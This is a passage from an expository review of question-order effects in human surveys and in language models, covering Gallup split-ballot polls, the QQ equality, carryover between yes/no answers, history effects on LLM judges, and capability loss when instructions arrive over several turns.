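In 2002, David Moore of Gallup sorted order effects by how the two answers change, without deciding which mechanism is responsible. In a consistency effect, the ratings of two people or groups are closer together when each comes second than when each comes first. In a contrast effect, they are further apart. In an additive effect, both ratings are higher when they come second, and in a subtractive effect, both are lower. Moore illustrated each pattern with a Gallup poll, and Wang and Busemeyer give the full results. The table leaves out respondents without an opinion, so its figures for Clinton and Gore are higher than those above.

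| Pattern | Question | Yes when asked first | Yes when asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Is Clinton honest? | 53.5% | 58.8% |
| | Is Gore honest? | 76.2% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | Is Newt Gingrich honest? | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| | Is Bob Dole honest? | 68.7% | 71.4% |
| Additive | Do many white people dislike black people? | 41.6% | 53.9% |
| | Do many black people dislike white people? | 46.1% | 56.0% |
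| Subtractive | Should Pete Rose be eligible for the Hall of Fame? | 66.2% | 53.9% |
| | Should Joe Jackson be eligible? | 48.3% | 35.6% |

Gingrich and Dole were both leading Republicans, and Clinton and Gore were Democrats in the same administration, yet the ratings of Gingrich and Dole moved apart while those of Clinton and Gore moved closer together. This would have been hard to predict from the wording, which was the same for all four men.

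Gallup did not expect everyone to know the two baseball players, so the interviewer introduced each with a sentence about the gambling scandal that had made him ineligible. Respondents who were asked about Jackson second had therefore already heard about Rose's gambling and answered a question about him. Because the experiment changed the information and the order together, it cannot show which of them lowered the ratings.

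### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer derived a prediction about such pairs that they call the QQ equality, for "quantum question". Suppose one group answers question A and then B, and another answers B and then A. Let $p_{AB}(\text{yes}, \text{no})$ be the probability of saying yes to A and then no to B in the first group, and $p_{BA}(\text{yes}, \text{no})$ the probability of saying yes to B and then no to A in the second. The equality states that

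$$p_{AB}(\text{yes}, \text{no}) + p_{AB}(\text{no}, \text{yes}) = p_{BA}(\text{yes}, \text{no}) + p_{BA}(\text{no}, \text{yes}).$$

If the equality holds, the probability that a person's two answers disagree is the same in both question orders, so the difference between these probabilities, called $q$, is zero. The order effect on each question can still be any size.

The poll on Clinton and Gore gives these shares:

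| Answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.47% | 2.55% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| No to both | 28.86% | 21.30% |

The two answers differ in 4.47 + 17.67 = 22.14% of cases with Clinton first and 2.55 + 19.91 = 22.46% with Gore first, so $q$ is about −0.3 points. The order mainly changed which answer people gave when they answered both questions the same way. With Gore first, the share saying yes to both was 7 points higher and the share saying no to both was nearly 8 points lower.

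One poll of this size is a weak test. The standard error of $q$ is about 2.8 points, so a true difference of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) provide much better evidence in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. They tested the equality on 72 datasets, 70 from national surveys with between 651 and 3,006 participants each and two from laboratory experiments, and it held closely across them. Among Moore's four polls, the one about the baseball players is the exception, with 34.2% disagreement in one order and 19.0% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer expected this because their derivation assumes that only the earlier question and its answer come between the two measurements.

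The derivation borrows the mathematics of quantum physics but makes no claim about physics in the brain. A person's state of mind is a vector $\psi$ of length 1. Answering yes to A projects this vector onto a subspace, an operation written $P$, and answering no applies $I - P$, where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. $R$ and $I - R$ do the same for B. The probability of a sequence of answers is the squared length of the vector that remains after the projections. The probability of disagreement with A first is then

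$$\lVert (I-R)P\psi \rVert^2 + \lVert R(I-P)\psi \rVert^2 = \langle \psi,\,(P + R - PR - RP)\,\psi \rangle.$$

Exchanging $P$ and $R$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the order doesn't affect disagreement. The order can still change the individual answers, because projecting onto one subspace and then another generally gives a different vector from projecting in the reverse order.

Much simpler processes can satisfy the equality too. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes respondents who repeat their first answer with probability $r$ and otherwise answer the second question as if it stood alone. If $a$ and $b$ are the shares who say yes to A and B when asked first, the answers disagree with probability

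$$(1-r)\,[\,a(1-b) + (1-a)b\,]$$

in either order. With $a$ = 50%, $b$ = 70% and $r$ = 0.3, disagreement is always 35%, while A rises to 56% in second place and B falls to 64%. This looks a lot like Clinton and Gore, and there is nothing quantum about it.

This simple version can produce only consistency effects. It also implies that the shift grows with the gap between $a$ and $b$, but Kang notes that Wang and colleagues found almost no such relationship in the surveys (a correlation of 0.04). *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* addresses these limits with a wider class of models in which people may repeat their choice.

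According to *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, the standard form of the quantum model cannot account for both order effects and people who give the same answer when a question is repeated. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, reply with an experiment in which 325 people answered a question, then a related one, and then the original question again. They report that the results support the quantum model's prediction that the question in between makes the original answer uncertain again.

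The equality is mainly useful to a tester as a regularity to check. A value of $q$ near zero does not rule out order effects or identify their cause. A large value suggests that something besides the earlier question differed between the two orders, as in the baseball poll.

### Item position in school tests

Order effects occur on questions with correct answers as well as on opinion questions. Large school assessments often give pupils different booklets, so that the same item is near the beginning for some and near the end for others. Pupils tend to do worse on an item when it comes late, because they are tired, short of time or no longer trying. Earlier items can also make later ones easier by giving pupils practice. Both effects can occur even when neighbouring questions are about unrelated subjects.

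Question order matters most when testers rearrange a test and then compare results over time. In the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tracks what pupils know by giving some of the same items to samples of pupils every few years. Its 1986 reading results fell so steeply from 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds that the organisers doubted the fall was real. The reading items were mostly the same, but in 1984 pupils had worked on them alongside writing, whereas in 1986 they shared booklets with other subjects. Their order and timing had also changed.

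In 1988, the organisers gave both kinds of booklet to random groups of pupils. Those with the 1986 booklets did worse on the same reading items, and this difference accounted for much of the apparent decline. The original comparison was confounded in the narrow sense, because what came before each item had changed along with the year. A benchmark that runs many questions in one conversation can be confounded in the same way if its maintainers insert new questions after testing one model and before testing the next.

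Even a small effect of item position can distort a national average. Suppose that 70% of pupils solve a typical reading item at the start of a booklet and 67% solve it at the end. A 3-point difference on one item is easy to miss. But if a redesign moves every reading item from the start to the end, the national reading average falls by 3 points, which could look like the result of a failed school reform.

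### How large the effects are

The famous experiments exaggerate the usual effect of question order, because researchers chose questions that they hoped would show an effect. Strack and colleagues cite a 1985 review by Schuman and Graham Kalton, which examined many questionnaire results and concluded that order effects occur "only under very special circumstances". Smith found only weak evidence for general effects of a question's position in a survey, such as growing fatigue or growing trust in the interviewer, and the effects were slight.

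Stark and colleagues provide the best estimate of order effects for well-known question pairs. Between 2013 and 2015, they repeated the abortion experiment in 14 samples from 12 countries. They also repeated, in 11 samples, a 1947 experiment on whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money on elections. Altogether 25,640 people took part. In the 1947 experiment, support for allowing unions to spend fell from 23% when that question came first to 16% when it came second, while support for allowing businesses to spend rose from 13% to 24%.

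In the new samples, the median abortion effect was between 10 and 11 points. It was about 21 points in both German samples and not significant in Japan. The election experiment showed effects, mostly of about 4 to 6 points, in countries where people favoured one side over the other, but not in the four samples where support for the two was about equal. The norm of evenhandedness predicts this pattern, because it gives people who already treat both sides alike no reason to change their answers. Although the question pairs had an established order effect, only 22 of the 50 comparisons between the two orders, across all questions and samples, were statistically significant.

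Education did little to reduce question-order effects. The researchers ran 100 tests of whether the effect differed by education level. Five were significant, the number expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. When they combined all the samples, the abortion effect was slightly weaker among more educated respondents.

Question order can also change many individual answers without changing the average, if it pushes people with different views in opposite directions. Smith looked at a survey in which some people were asked whether they agreed with six statements about alienation (for instance, that the rich get richer) before saying how much confidence they had in major companies. Among those who agreed with three of the statements, 10% had a great deal of confidence when the statements came first, compared with 33% when the question about companies came first. Among those who agreed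 with none, the figures were 52% and 40%. The groups had between 40 and 94 members, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

The rankings of countries changed little with question order. For each of the four questions, Stark and colleagues found a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.99 between countries' results when the question came first and their results when it came second. They conclude that a researcher comparing countries would reach nearly the same conclusions with either order. This supports defending single-turn leaderboards on the grounds that conversation history shifts models' scores but should preserve their rankings.

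Small differences between countries were less reliable, as in the invented example of models A and B. When the question about a woman who wants no more children came first, support was 80.1% in Canada and 80.2% in one of the German samples. When it came second, support was 72.1% in Canada and 59.6% in the German sample, so the gap grew from 0.1 to 12.5 points. The correlation stayed high because support ranged from about 40% to over 90% across countries, and most of the order effects were much smaller than that range.

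### From respondents to language models

The logic of the split-ballot design applies unchanged to language models, as do several of its lessons. An order effect may depend on the answer to the earlier question, may change with a one-sentence introduction, and may appear in correlations but not in averages. A model trained on human conversations may well have learned their norms, such as avoiding repetition, but a shift in its answers similar to one seen in people does not show that a similar process caused it.

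Models have an advantage over human subjects because a tester can reset them. Once a person has answered the question about Russian reporters, a tester cannot observe how that person would have responded without hearing it, so a split-ballot experiment measures only the average effect on a group. With a model, the tester can ask the same question under both histories as often as needed and measure the history effect for each question separately. The tester can also randomly assign the earlier answer by writing it into the transcript. This solves the problem with Smith's comparison, where the people who refused the Russian reporters had chosen that answer themselves.

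Fatigue is a poorer analogy. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (Zhang, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) notes that people who face a long questionnaire more often give identical answers to a run of questions to save effort, and that some say no early on to avoid follow-up questions. A model does not get tired, but it may imitate a pattern in its own earlier answers. Late questions can also suffer because, as Anthropic warns, accuracy declines as the context fills. The remedy is different, since starting a new conversation removes the accumulated text at once, whereas a tired person needs a break.

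The analogy is weakest where survey researchers rely on having many respondents. If 60% of a sample say yes, most respondents may be quite certain of their answers and simply disagree with one another. If a model outputs yes in 60% of its runs, the split reflects variability within a single respondent, and a thousand runs make the estimate more precise without adding respondents. Kang stresses that reading a model's token probabilities as if they were a population's answers is an assumption that has to be tested. An order effect measured precisely in one model may also not appear in another.

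A link between two answers means something different in a survey of many people than in a test of a single model. In the Gallup poll, 22% of people gave different answers about Clinton and Gore. If the two answers had been unrelated, and the same shares had said yes as when each question came first, 48% would have given different answers. Much of the gap presumably arises because some Americans trusted both Democrats and others trusted neither, which would link the answers even if nobody had heard the two questions together. A single model has no such differences between respondents, so its answers to questions asked in separate conversations are independent draws. With the same two percentages, they would differ 48% of the time. If they differ only 22% of the time when both questions are in one conversation, the whole gap is due to carryover.

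## How one question changes a model's answer to the next

To isolate carryover, a tester can write the model's first answer into the transcript, ask a second question, and then repeat the conversation with the opposite first answer. Any difference in the second answer must come from the change to the first. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) ran this test on 22 open-weight models in November.

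### The effect of one earlier Yes or No

The models belong to the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Armstrong chose 120 subjects of four kinds (activities, foods, animals and social groups) and wrote six yes/no questions for each kind. For chess, the questions include whether it is a sport, whether it is a game and whether it is dangerous. Pairing the six questions in both orders gives 30 ordered pairs per subject and 3,600 in all. The system prompt told the model to answer in one word, as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey.

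Armstrong measured the second answer in log-odds, $\ell$, and defined the coupling, $\kappa$, as the shift caused by changing the first answer from No to Yes:

$$\ell = \ln\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}, \qquad \kappa(q_1, q_2) = \ell(q_2 \mid \text{Yes to } q_1) - \ell(q_2 \mid \text{No to } q_1).$$

If the probability of a second Yes is 73% after a Yes and 50% after a No, the log-odds are 1 and 0, and the coupling is the difference between them, 1. A positive coupling means that the second answer moves towards the first. Unlike in a split-ballot experiment, the model is asked the earlier question in both conditions, so the coupling doesn't include any effect of merely asking it.

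In 21 of the 22 models, the first answer changed the probability of a Yes to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. The exception was the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, where the average change was 71 points and always towards the first answer, so the model mostly repeated its first answer. Large models also showed the effect, with averages of 6 points for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 12 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

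The second answer often moved away from the first. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions and act as an assistant), fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling. Some negative couplings are sensible, since a model that has called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable as well. But logic can't be the whole explanation, because the same pair of questions can have a positive coupling in one model and a negative coupling in another.

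### A single internal direction

A language model processing a transcript keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates that list. For each of many questions, Armstrong took the list at the first answer when it was Yes and subtracted the list when it was No, then averaged the differences. This average gives a direction, $g$, in the space of possible lists.

To test whether this direction carries the effect, Armstrong removed it in the layers where later tokens take up information from the first answer. If $h$ is the list for one token, $g$ has length 1, and $m$ is the usual amount of $g$ in ordinary text, the edit is

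$$h \;\leftarrow\; h - (h \cdot g - m)\,g.$$

This sets the amount of $g$ to its usual value and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. Removing a random direction from the same layers left 75% to 106% of it in the instruction-tuned models.

A direction separating Yes from No would be expected to matter, since the two transcripts differ only in that word. Little of the coupling depended on the particular question. When Armstrong transplanted only the question-specific part of the difference from one conversation to the other, at a single layer, the transplant reproduced at most 16% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models. The second answer seems to depend mostly on whether the first was Yes or No, and much less on what the first question asked about. Explanations of order effects in surveys rely far more on content, such as the seriousness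 of a birth defect or the rights of foreign reporters.

In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, the direction evidently carries part of a general tendency to answer yes or no, as well as a record of the earlier answer. Even the least damaging version of the edit that removes it reversed 40% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers and 34% of Qwen3-4B's when questions were asked on their own. With the same edit, 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90% of their answers.

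### Why the same answer can have opposite effects

Armstrong next added a fixed amount of the direction to the conversation in which the first answer was No, and recorded how the second answer changed. For some questions, a push towards Yes made the second answer less likely to be Yes. This reverse effect was rare in base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and more common in the tuned versions.

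| Model | Average change in probability of Yes | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions with the reverse effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 15 points | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 9 points | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 9 points | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 9 points | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 7 points | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 17 points | 52% | 14% |
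| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 points | 12% | 96% |

The last model is a later release with the same base as the two above it. The base models mostly repeat their first answer, as expected of models trained to continue text. Instruction tuning weakens that pattern, but three matched pairs are too few to show how general this is, and Armstrong does not establish which part of the training is responsible. The sign of the coupling depends mainly on how the answer to the second question shifts with the direction, while how strongly the first answer registers along that direction predicts little.

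Changing only the system prompt reversed the effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. When Armstrong replaced the survey respondent in the prompt with "a helpful assistant", the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%, although the logical relations between the questions were the same. A tester who measured carryover under one prompt and corrected for it under the other would have made the error worse. In five other models, the parts of the network that transmit the effect stayed largely the same under both prompts, so a complete reversal may be unusual.

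These findings may not extend to much larger models. In the smallest models, the ten most influential attention heads (components that move information between tokens) accounted for all of the coupling, but in models with 70 billion parameters or more, they accounted for only 28% to 40% of it. Armstrong also inserted every first answer, and an answer that a model reaches by reasoning may affect the next one differently.

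### The QQ equality as an audit

Kang had tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 in July with a different tool, the QQ equality, which requires a respondent's two answers to disagree equally often in both question orders. Kang gave the model 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from old surveys, three were versions of these with the names changed in case the model had memorised the polls, and five were new.

For each pair, Kang asked the first question and recorded the probability of each answer. Kang then continued two copies of the conversation, each with a different answer written in as the model's own, and recorded the probabilities for the second question in both. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives the probability of every combination of answers without sampling. Kang repeated the procedure with the questions in the other order to calculate $q$, the difference in disagreement between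 the orders. Five pairs satisfied the equality to within 2 percentage points and 13 violated it.

A result of this kind says little about what happens inside the model. As with people, both the quantum model and a simple habit of repeating the first answer can satisfy the equality. A violation is almost as hard to interpret. If respondents repeat a Yes with probability $r_y$ and a No with probability $r_n$, and $a$ and $b$ are again the shares who say yes to each question when it comes first, Kang shows that

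$$q = (r_n - r_y)(a - b).$$

With $a$ = 50%, $b$ = 70%, $r_n$ = 0.5 and $r_y$ = 0.1, $q$ is −8 points. This violation of the equality would come entirely from a stronger tendency to repeat No than Yes. Other processes could produce the same value, since the equality is also violated when the rate of repetition differs between the two question orders.

One of Kang's question pairs satisfied the equality despite large order effects. With question A first, the model answered yes to both questions with probability 38.7% and no to both with probability 61.3%. With question B first, it answered no to both every time. The order therefore changed the probability of a yes to each question by 39 points, but $q$ was zero because the two answers never disagreed in either order.

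Even the 38.7% is misleading, because it averages two very different results. Kang labelled the answer options A and B, then repeated the test with the labels exchanged. Kang's figures imply that the probability of two yeses was about 68% with one labelling and 9% with the other. Exchanging the labels changed the conclusion about the equality for 4 of the 13 pairs with lettered options. For one pair taken from a 1997 survey, $q$ was −56 points with one labelling and +92 with the other.

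### Answers too certain to stand in for a survey

The labels could have such large effects because the model almost always strongly favored one option. Kang calls a pair saturated if one option had a probability above 99% in more than half of the pair's recorded results, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. Kang then told the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll. This was possible for eight pairs, and seven of those were also saturated.

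In a human survey, $q$ summarises the answers of many people who disagree, whereas in a saturated model it mostly depends on whether a near-certain answer has flipped. For one question pair from 1979, the change to a survey respondent moved $q$ from about −1 point to −100, the lowest possible value. The Gallup polls have no comparable jump, and a shift of a few points there reflects a few people in every hundred.

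All the technical checks passed, with the two option labels together receiving nearly all the probability and sampled conversations matching the calculated ones in spot checks. The probabilities were accurate, but they weren't a distribution of opinion. Kang suggests combining different personas or models to introduce differences between respondents, although violations of opposite sign could then cancel in the average.

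A pilot with one small model cannot show how common saturation is, but Armstrong's data suggest that it is widespread. In 67% of the evaluation pairs across the 19 instruction-tuned models, the model gave its answer to the second question at least 99% probability when that question was asked alone. Carryover can still be measured in log-odds in such cases. A fall of 2 in log-odds lowers a probability of 50% to 12%, but lowers one of 99.9% only to 99.3%. Armstrong can therefore detect an influence that a tester who counts answers would almost never see. That influence would matter only if something else brought the model closer to being undecided.

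### How earlier verdicts change later ones

Carryover has practical consequences when a language model used as a judge grades many items in one conversation to save tokens. Temkit (2026) tested 12 models in *AMEL*, first released in May. The models judged whether code was ready for production, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier items with their verdicts. The earlier verdicts were 90% no, 90% yes or evenly split.

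A model's most frequent verdict on an item differed from the one it gave in an empty conversation in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. Chance probably explains only a small part of this, because the models gave their majority verdict about 97% of the time when they judged an item alone. Verdicts tended to move more on items that the model was less certain about when it judged them alone (a correlation of 0.47). Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty.

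The direction of the shift is less clear than its existence. Temkit concludes that a history pulls verdicts towards its prevailing answer, and that histories on the whole push models towards "no". The paper's figures show the opposite. It defines the score for a mostly negative history as the change in the probability of "no", and this score averages −0.113, so "no" became 11 points less likely on average. In a separate run on code review, Temkit recorded token probabilities for GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B. Every kind of history, including the mostly negative ones, raised the probability of "yes" above its 13–14% baseline.

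By the paper's own definition, a "yes" became about 11 points more likely after mostly negative verdicts, 10 after an even mix and 5 after mostly positive ones. This looks like a contrast effect on top of a general drift towards approval, as if borderline code seemed better after a run of bad code. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that grading several criteria together also made a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, more permissive, with smaller effects on GPT-OSS-20B.

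Contrast also appears in newer commercial models. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Each batch contained every proposal once, so a rejection left slightly better proposals for the remaining places, which can account for up to 3.4 points of the 6.4-point gap. When Li and Ding fitted a statistical model that estimates each proposal's quality separately, they still found that an acceptance made another acceptance less likely for all three judges. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, verdicts up to three places back influenced the current one.

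These designs can't separate the effect of the earlier verdict from that of the earlier item, because good items usually get positive verdicts. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varies the two independently and finds that the facts of past cases produce contrast, while their recorded outcomes pull new decisions in the opposite direction. The net effect of a history could therefore be positive or negative, depending on which influence is stronger.

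Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, also find that both earlier verdicts and the texts of other items affect a model's decisions. They gave models 25 items in a single prompt and edited either the verdicts already written or the texts of the other items. Substituting verdicts from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and substituting texts changed 9% to 26%. Assigning the items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions on harmful comments and short exam answers for five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 6% to 15% for four models with 14 to 32 billion. Some of these changes were noise, since trivial edits to the prompt also changed decisions, but in every group new batches changed at least 4 percentage points more decisions than trivial edits did.

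Little of this would have shown up in a benchmark score. For the five smaller models, AUROC, a standard measure of agreement with human labels (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking), changed by at most 0.033 between batched and separate grading, because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out, as in the survey on confidence in companies. Averaging over many batches did not help much either. The majority verdict from 15 random batches still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases. On the easier task of deciding whether a product review was favourable, a new batch changed fewer than 4% of decisions.

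Unrelated conversation shifts a model's answers much less. Temkit replaced 50 earlier code reviews with 50 factual exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, and compared the shift on the same 21 pieces of code.

| Model | After 50 evenly split verdicts | After 50 factual exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 30 points | 5 points (not significant) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45 points | 18 points |

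Length alone therefore explains little of the effect in GPT-4.1 Nano and somewhat more in Llama. Both are small models, and history mattered most in code review. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had average scores about a third of GPT-4.1 Nano's across the three domains, but history still affected both.

### Which survey effects have a counterpart in models

In an early comparison of language models with survey respondents, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues found little resemblance (*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, 2024). They tested nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation on 2,578 pairs of questions, changing the wording or answer options in ways known to affect people, such as asking respondents to agree with a statement or reversing the list of options. No model reproduced all five human biases, and every model reacted significantly to misspellings that people ignore. Those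 models are long out of date, and the study did not vary which question came first, so its result is not direct evidence about carryover.

Later work also finds that models respond to the position of an answer option differently from people. People answering a written questionnaire tend to favour options near the top of a list, but Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, found that all nine models they tested favoured the last option.

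The order of evidence matters too, and for people its effect depends on whether they update their opinion as each item arrives or only at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths varied this timing for language models and found position biases opposite to those of people (*Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, ICLR 2026). The biases were stronger in newer models, so further progress may not remove them.

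Two of the survey effects have reasonably clear counterparts in language models. Models often repeat an earlier answer, which resembles the consistency effect in the Clinton and Gore poll, although the evidence suggests that the earlier word Yes or No mainly causes this, rather than a norm of evenhandedness. Model judges also show contrast between successive items. Xie and Alanwar note that people, too, rate things relative to others they have seen and avoid long streaks of the same decision.

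The evidence that a topic stays on the respondent's mind is weaker. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined questions that occurred more than once across 100 conversations with Llama-3.1-Instruct. The same question sometimes received different answers, generally more often in conversations that stayed on one topic. This is consistent with related material having a stronger influence, but it doesn't show that the model recalled different considerations, as a person might.

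Temkit's verdicts showed nothing like fatigue, shifting no more after fifty turns than after five. None of these experiments tested the norm against repeating oneself. Testing it would require the joint introduction that Strack and colleagues used, and enough variety among simulated respondents for a correlation to be informative. A saturated model would give the same pair of answers every time, so the correlation could not be calculated.

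## Capability when a task is revealed over several turns

In the carryover experiments, every question was complete in itself, but people also spread a single task over several messages, adding a requirement each time they see a reply. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects capability by splitting the instructions for single-turn benchmark tasks into pieces and giving models one piece per turn. Scores fell by an average of 39% across 15 models.

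### Cutting an instruction into shards

The researchers call the pieces shards. To make them, a language model splits a problem into segments and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. The first shard always states the goal, and each of the others adds one piece of information. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60 for a fight with his sister. The first shard is "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?"

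To check that sharding lost no information, the researchers ran each task ten times with the original text, ten times with all the shards in one message, and ten times with those shards shuffled. They rejected an instruction if either sharded version scored below 80% of the original's score. Two of the researchers also read every remaining instruction.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fits the last reply, so a model that asks how fast Jay works will be told. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the shards run out, and the model is scored on its best answer. This rule favours the sharded condition over a single-turn test because the model may get several attempts instead of one. The researchers read several hundred conversations and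 found that simulation errors had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of them.

### Three conditions and what they isolate

Every model received each task in three forms: the original instruction, a list of all the shards in one message, and a conversation that revealed one shard per turn. Comparing the original with the list shows the effect of rewording, because both provide everything at once. Comparing the list with the conversation shows the effect of spreading the same information over several turns, with the model's own replies in between.

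The researchers prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks and ran each instruction ten times per model and condition, which came to more than 200,000 conversations. These are the scores, out of 100, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models on the original instructions:

| Task | Original instruction | All shards in one message | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
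| Write a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Choose the right software commands | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Solve a school maths problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Write a caption for a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarise documents with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

On average, models scored about 95% of their original result with the list and 61% in the sharded conversation, so rewording explains little of the 39% fall. That fall is relative, equivalent to a drop from 90 points to 55. Fourteen of the 15 models, including the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse in the sharded conversation on every task they ran. The exception was Cohere's Command-A, which scored 27.7 on table captions with the original instruction and 27.9 with shards.

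The claim that history shifts scores but preserves rankings largely holds for average scores here, but it can fail on individual tasks. Across the 13 models that ran all six tasks, the rank correlation between average scores on the original instructions and in sharded conversations is 0.95, about as high as for countries in the survey experiments. But at choosing software commands, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B by 15 points when it had the original instruction, and lost to it by 9 points when the instruction came in shards. A developer who needs a model for one kind of work therefore can't rely on the overall ranking.

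### Aptitude and unreliability

An average can fall because a model no longer reaches good answers or because it reaches them less consistently. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues took the set of scores $S$ from repeated runs of one instruction and defined aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

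Suppose a model writes ten summaries in each of two conditions, with these invented scores:

| Condition | Scores in ascending order | Mean | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 70, 70, 75, 80, 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90 | 80.5 | 90 | 90 − 70 = 20 |
| One shard per turn | 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 85, 85 | 54.0 | 85 | 85 − 20 = 65 |

The mean falls by 26.5 points although the best summaries are almost as good as before. The real results follow the same pattern, with aptitude falling by an average of 16% and unreliability rising by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, aptitude fell from 83 to 71 and unreliability rose from 13 to 50. Llama-3.1-8B's unreliability was already 49 with complete instructions and rose only to 56. Strong models therefore lost most of their advantage in consistency.

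Aptitude and unreliability can be misleading on the four of the six tasks that are pass or fail. A model that solves an instruction in eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If it solves the same instruction in only two runs out of ten, neither figure changes, despite three quarters fewer successes. A small loss of aptitude means that a lucky run can still succeed, which doesn't help a user who has only one conversation.

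Lowering the temperature leaves most of the unreliability in sharded conversations. With complete instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 at temperature 1 to 2.8 at temperature 0. In sharded conversations it fell only from 41.0 to 29.7, even when the simulated user was also at temperature 0. Commercial models' replies can still vary slightly at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

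Reliability can fall even when an instruction is split into only two shards. In one experiment, researchers split each of 31 complex instructions into one to eight shards. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with one shard, 49 with two and 71 with eight.

### How the conversations go wrong

In one conversation, the user asks Llama-3.1-8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries without saying what he baked. The model invents four kinds and begins to calculate. Over the next turns, the user mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, and the model adds them to the invented ones. It gets 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but its final answer is 45,000 instead of the correct total of 85,000.

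Early guesses like this one were associated with lower scores. On the Python and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when they first attempted one in the last fifth. Answering early may not have caused the lower scores, because the models were free to answer at any point, and problems that lead to early guesses may also be harder to solve in conversation.

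Models also seemed to patch their earlier answers instead of starting again. Successive attempts grew longer, and even the correct Python programs were 27% longer in sharded conversations than with the original instruction. Longer replies also went with lower scores. Across ten runs of the same model on the same instruction, those with the shortest replies averaged 40.7 and those with the longest averaged 35.6. Task difficulty can't explain this gap, although the runs may have differed in other ways.

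In the summary task, the user supplies new documents at every turn, so the model's citations show which turns it drew on. After eight turns, 20% of citations were to documents from the latest turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to documents from turns two and three. This drop in citations to the middle turns was smaller for stronger models.

Much of this evidence suggests that the model's own replies partly cause the drop in performance. Confirming this requires changing those replies and rerunning the conversation. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* does so after finding the same kind of drop in five newer models.

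### Missing information or history

By the last turn of a sharded conversation the model has received every fact, so missing information doesn't explain the fall in performance, as it might for a model that receives "Which is better?" without the earlier messages.

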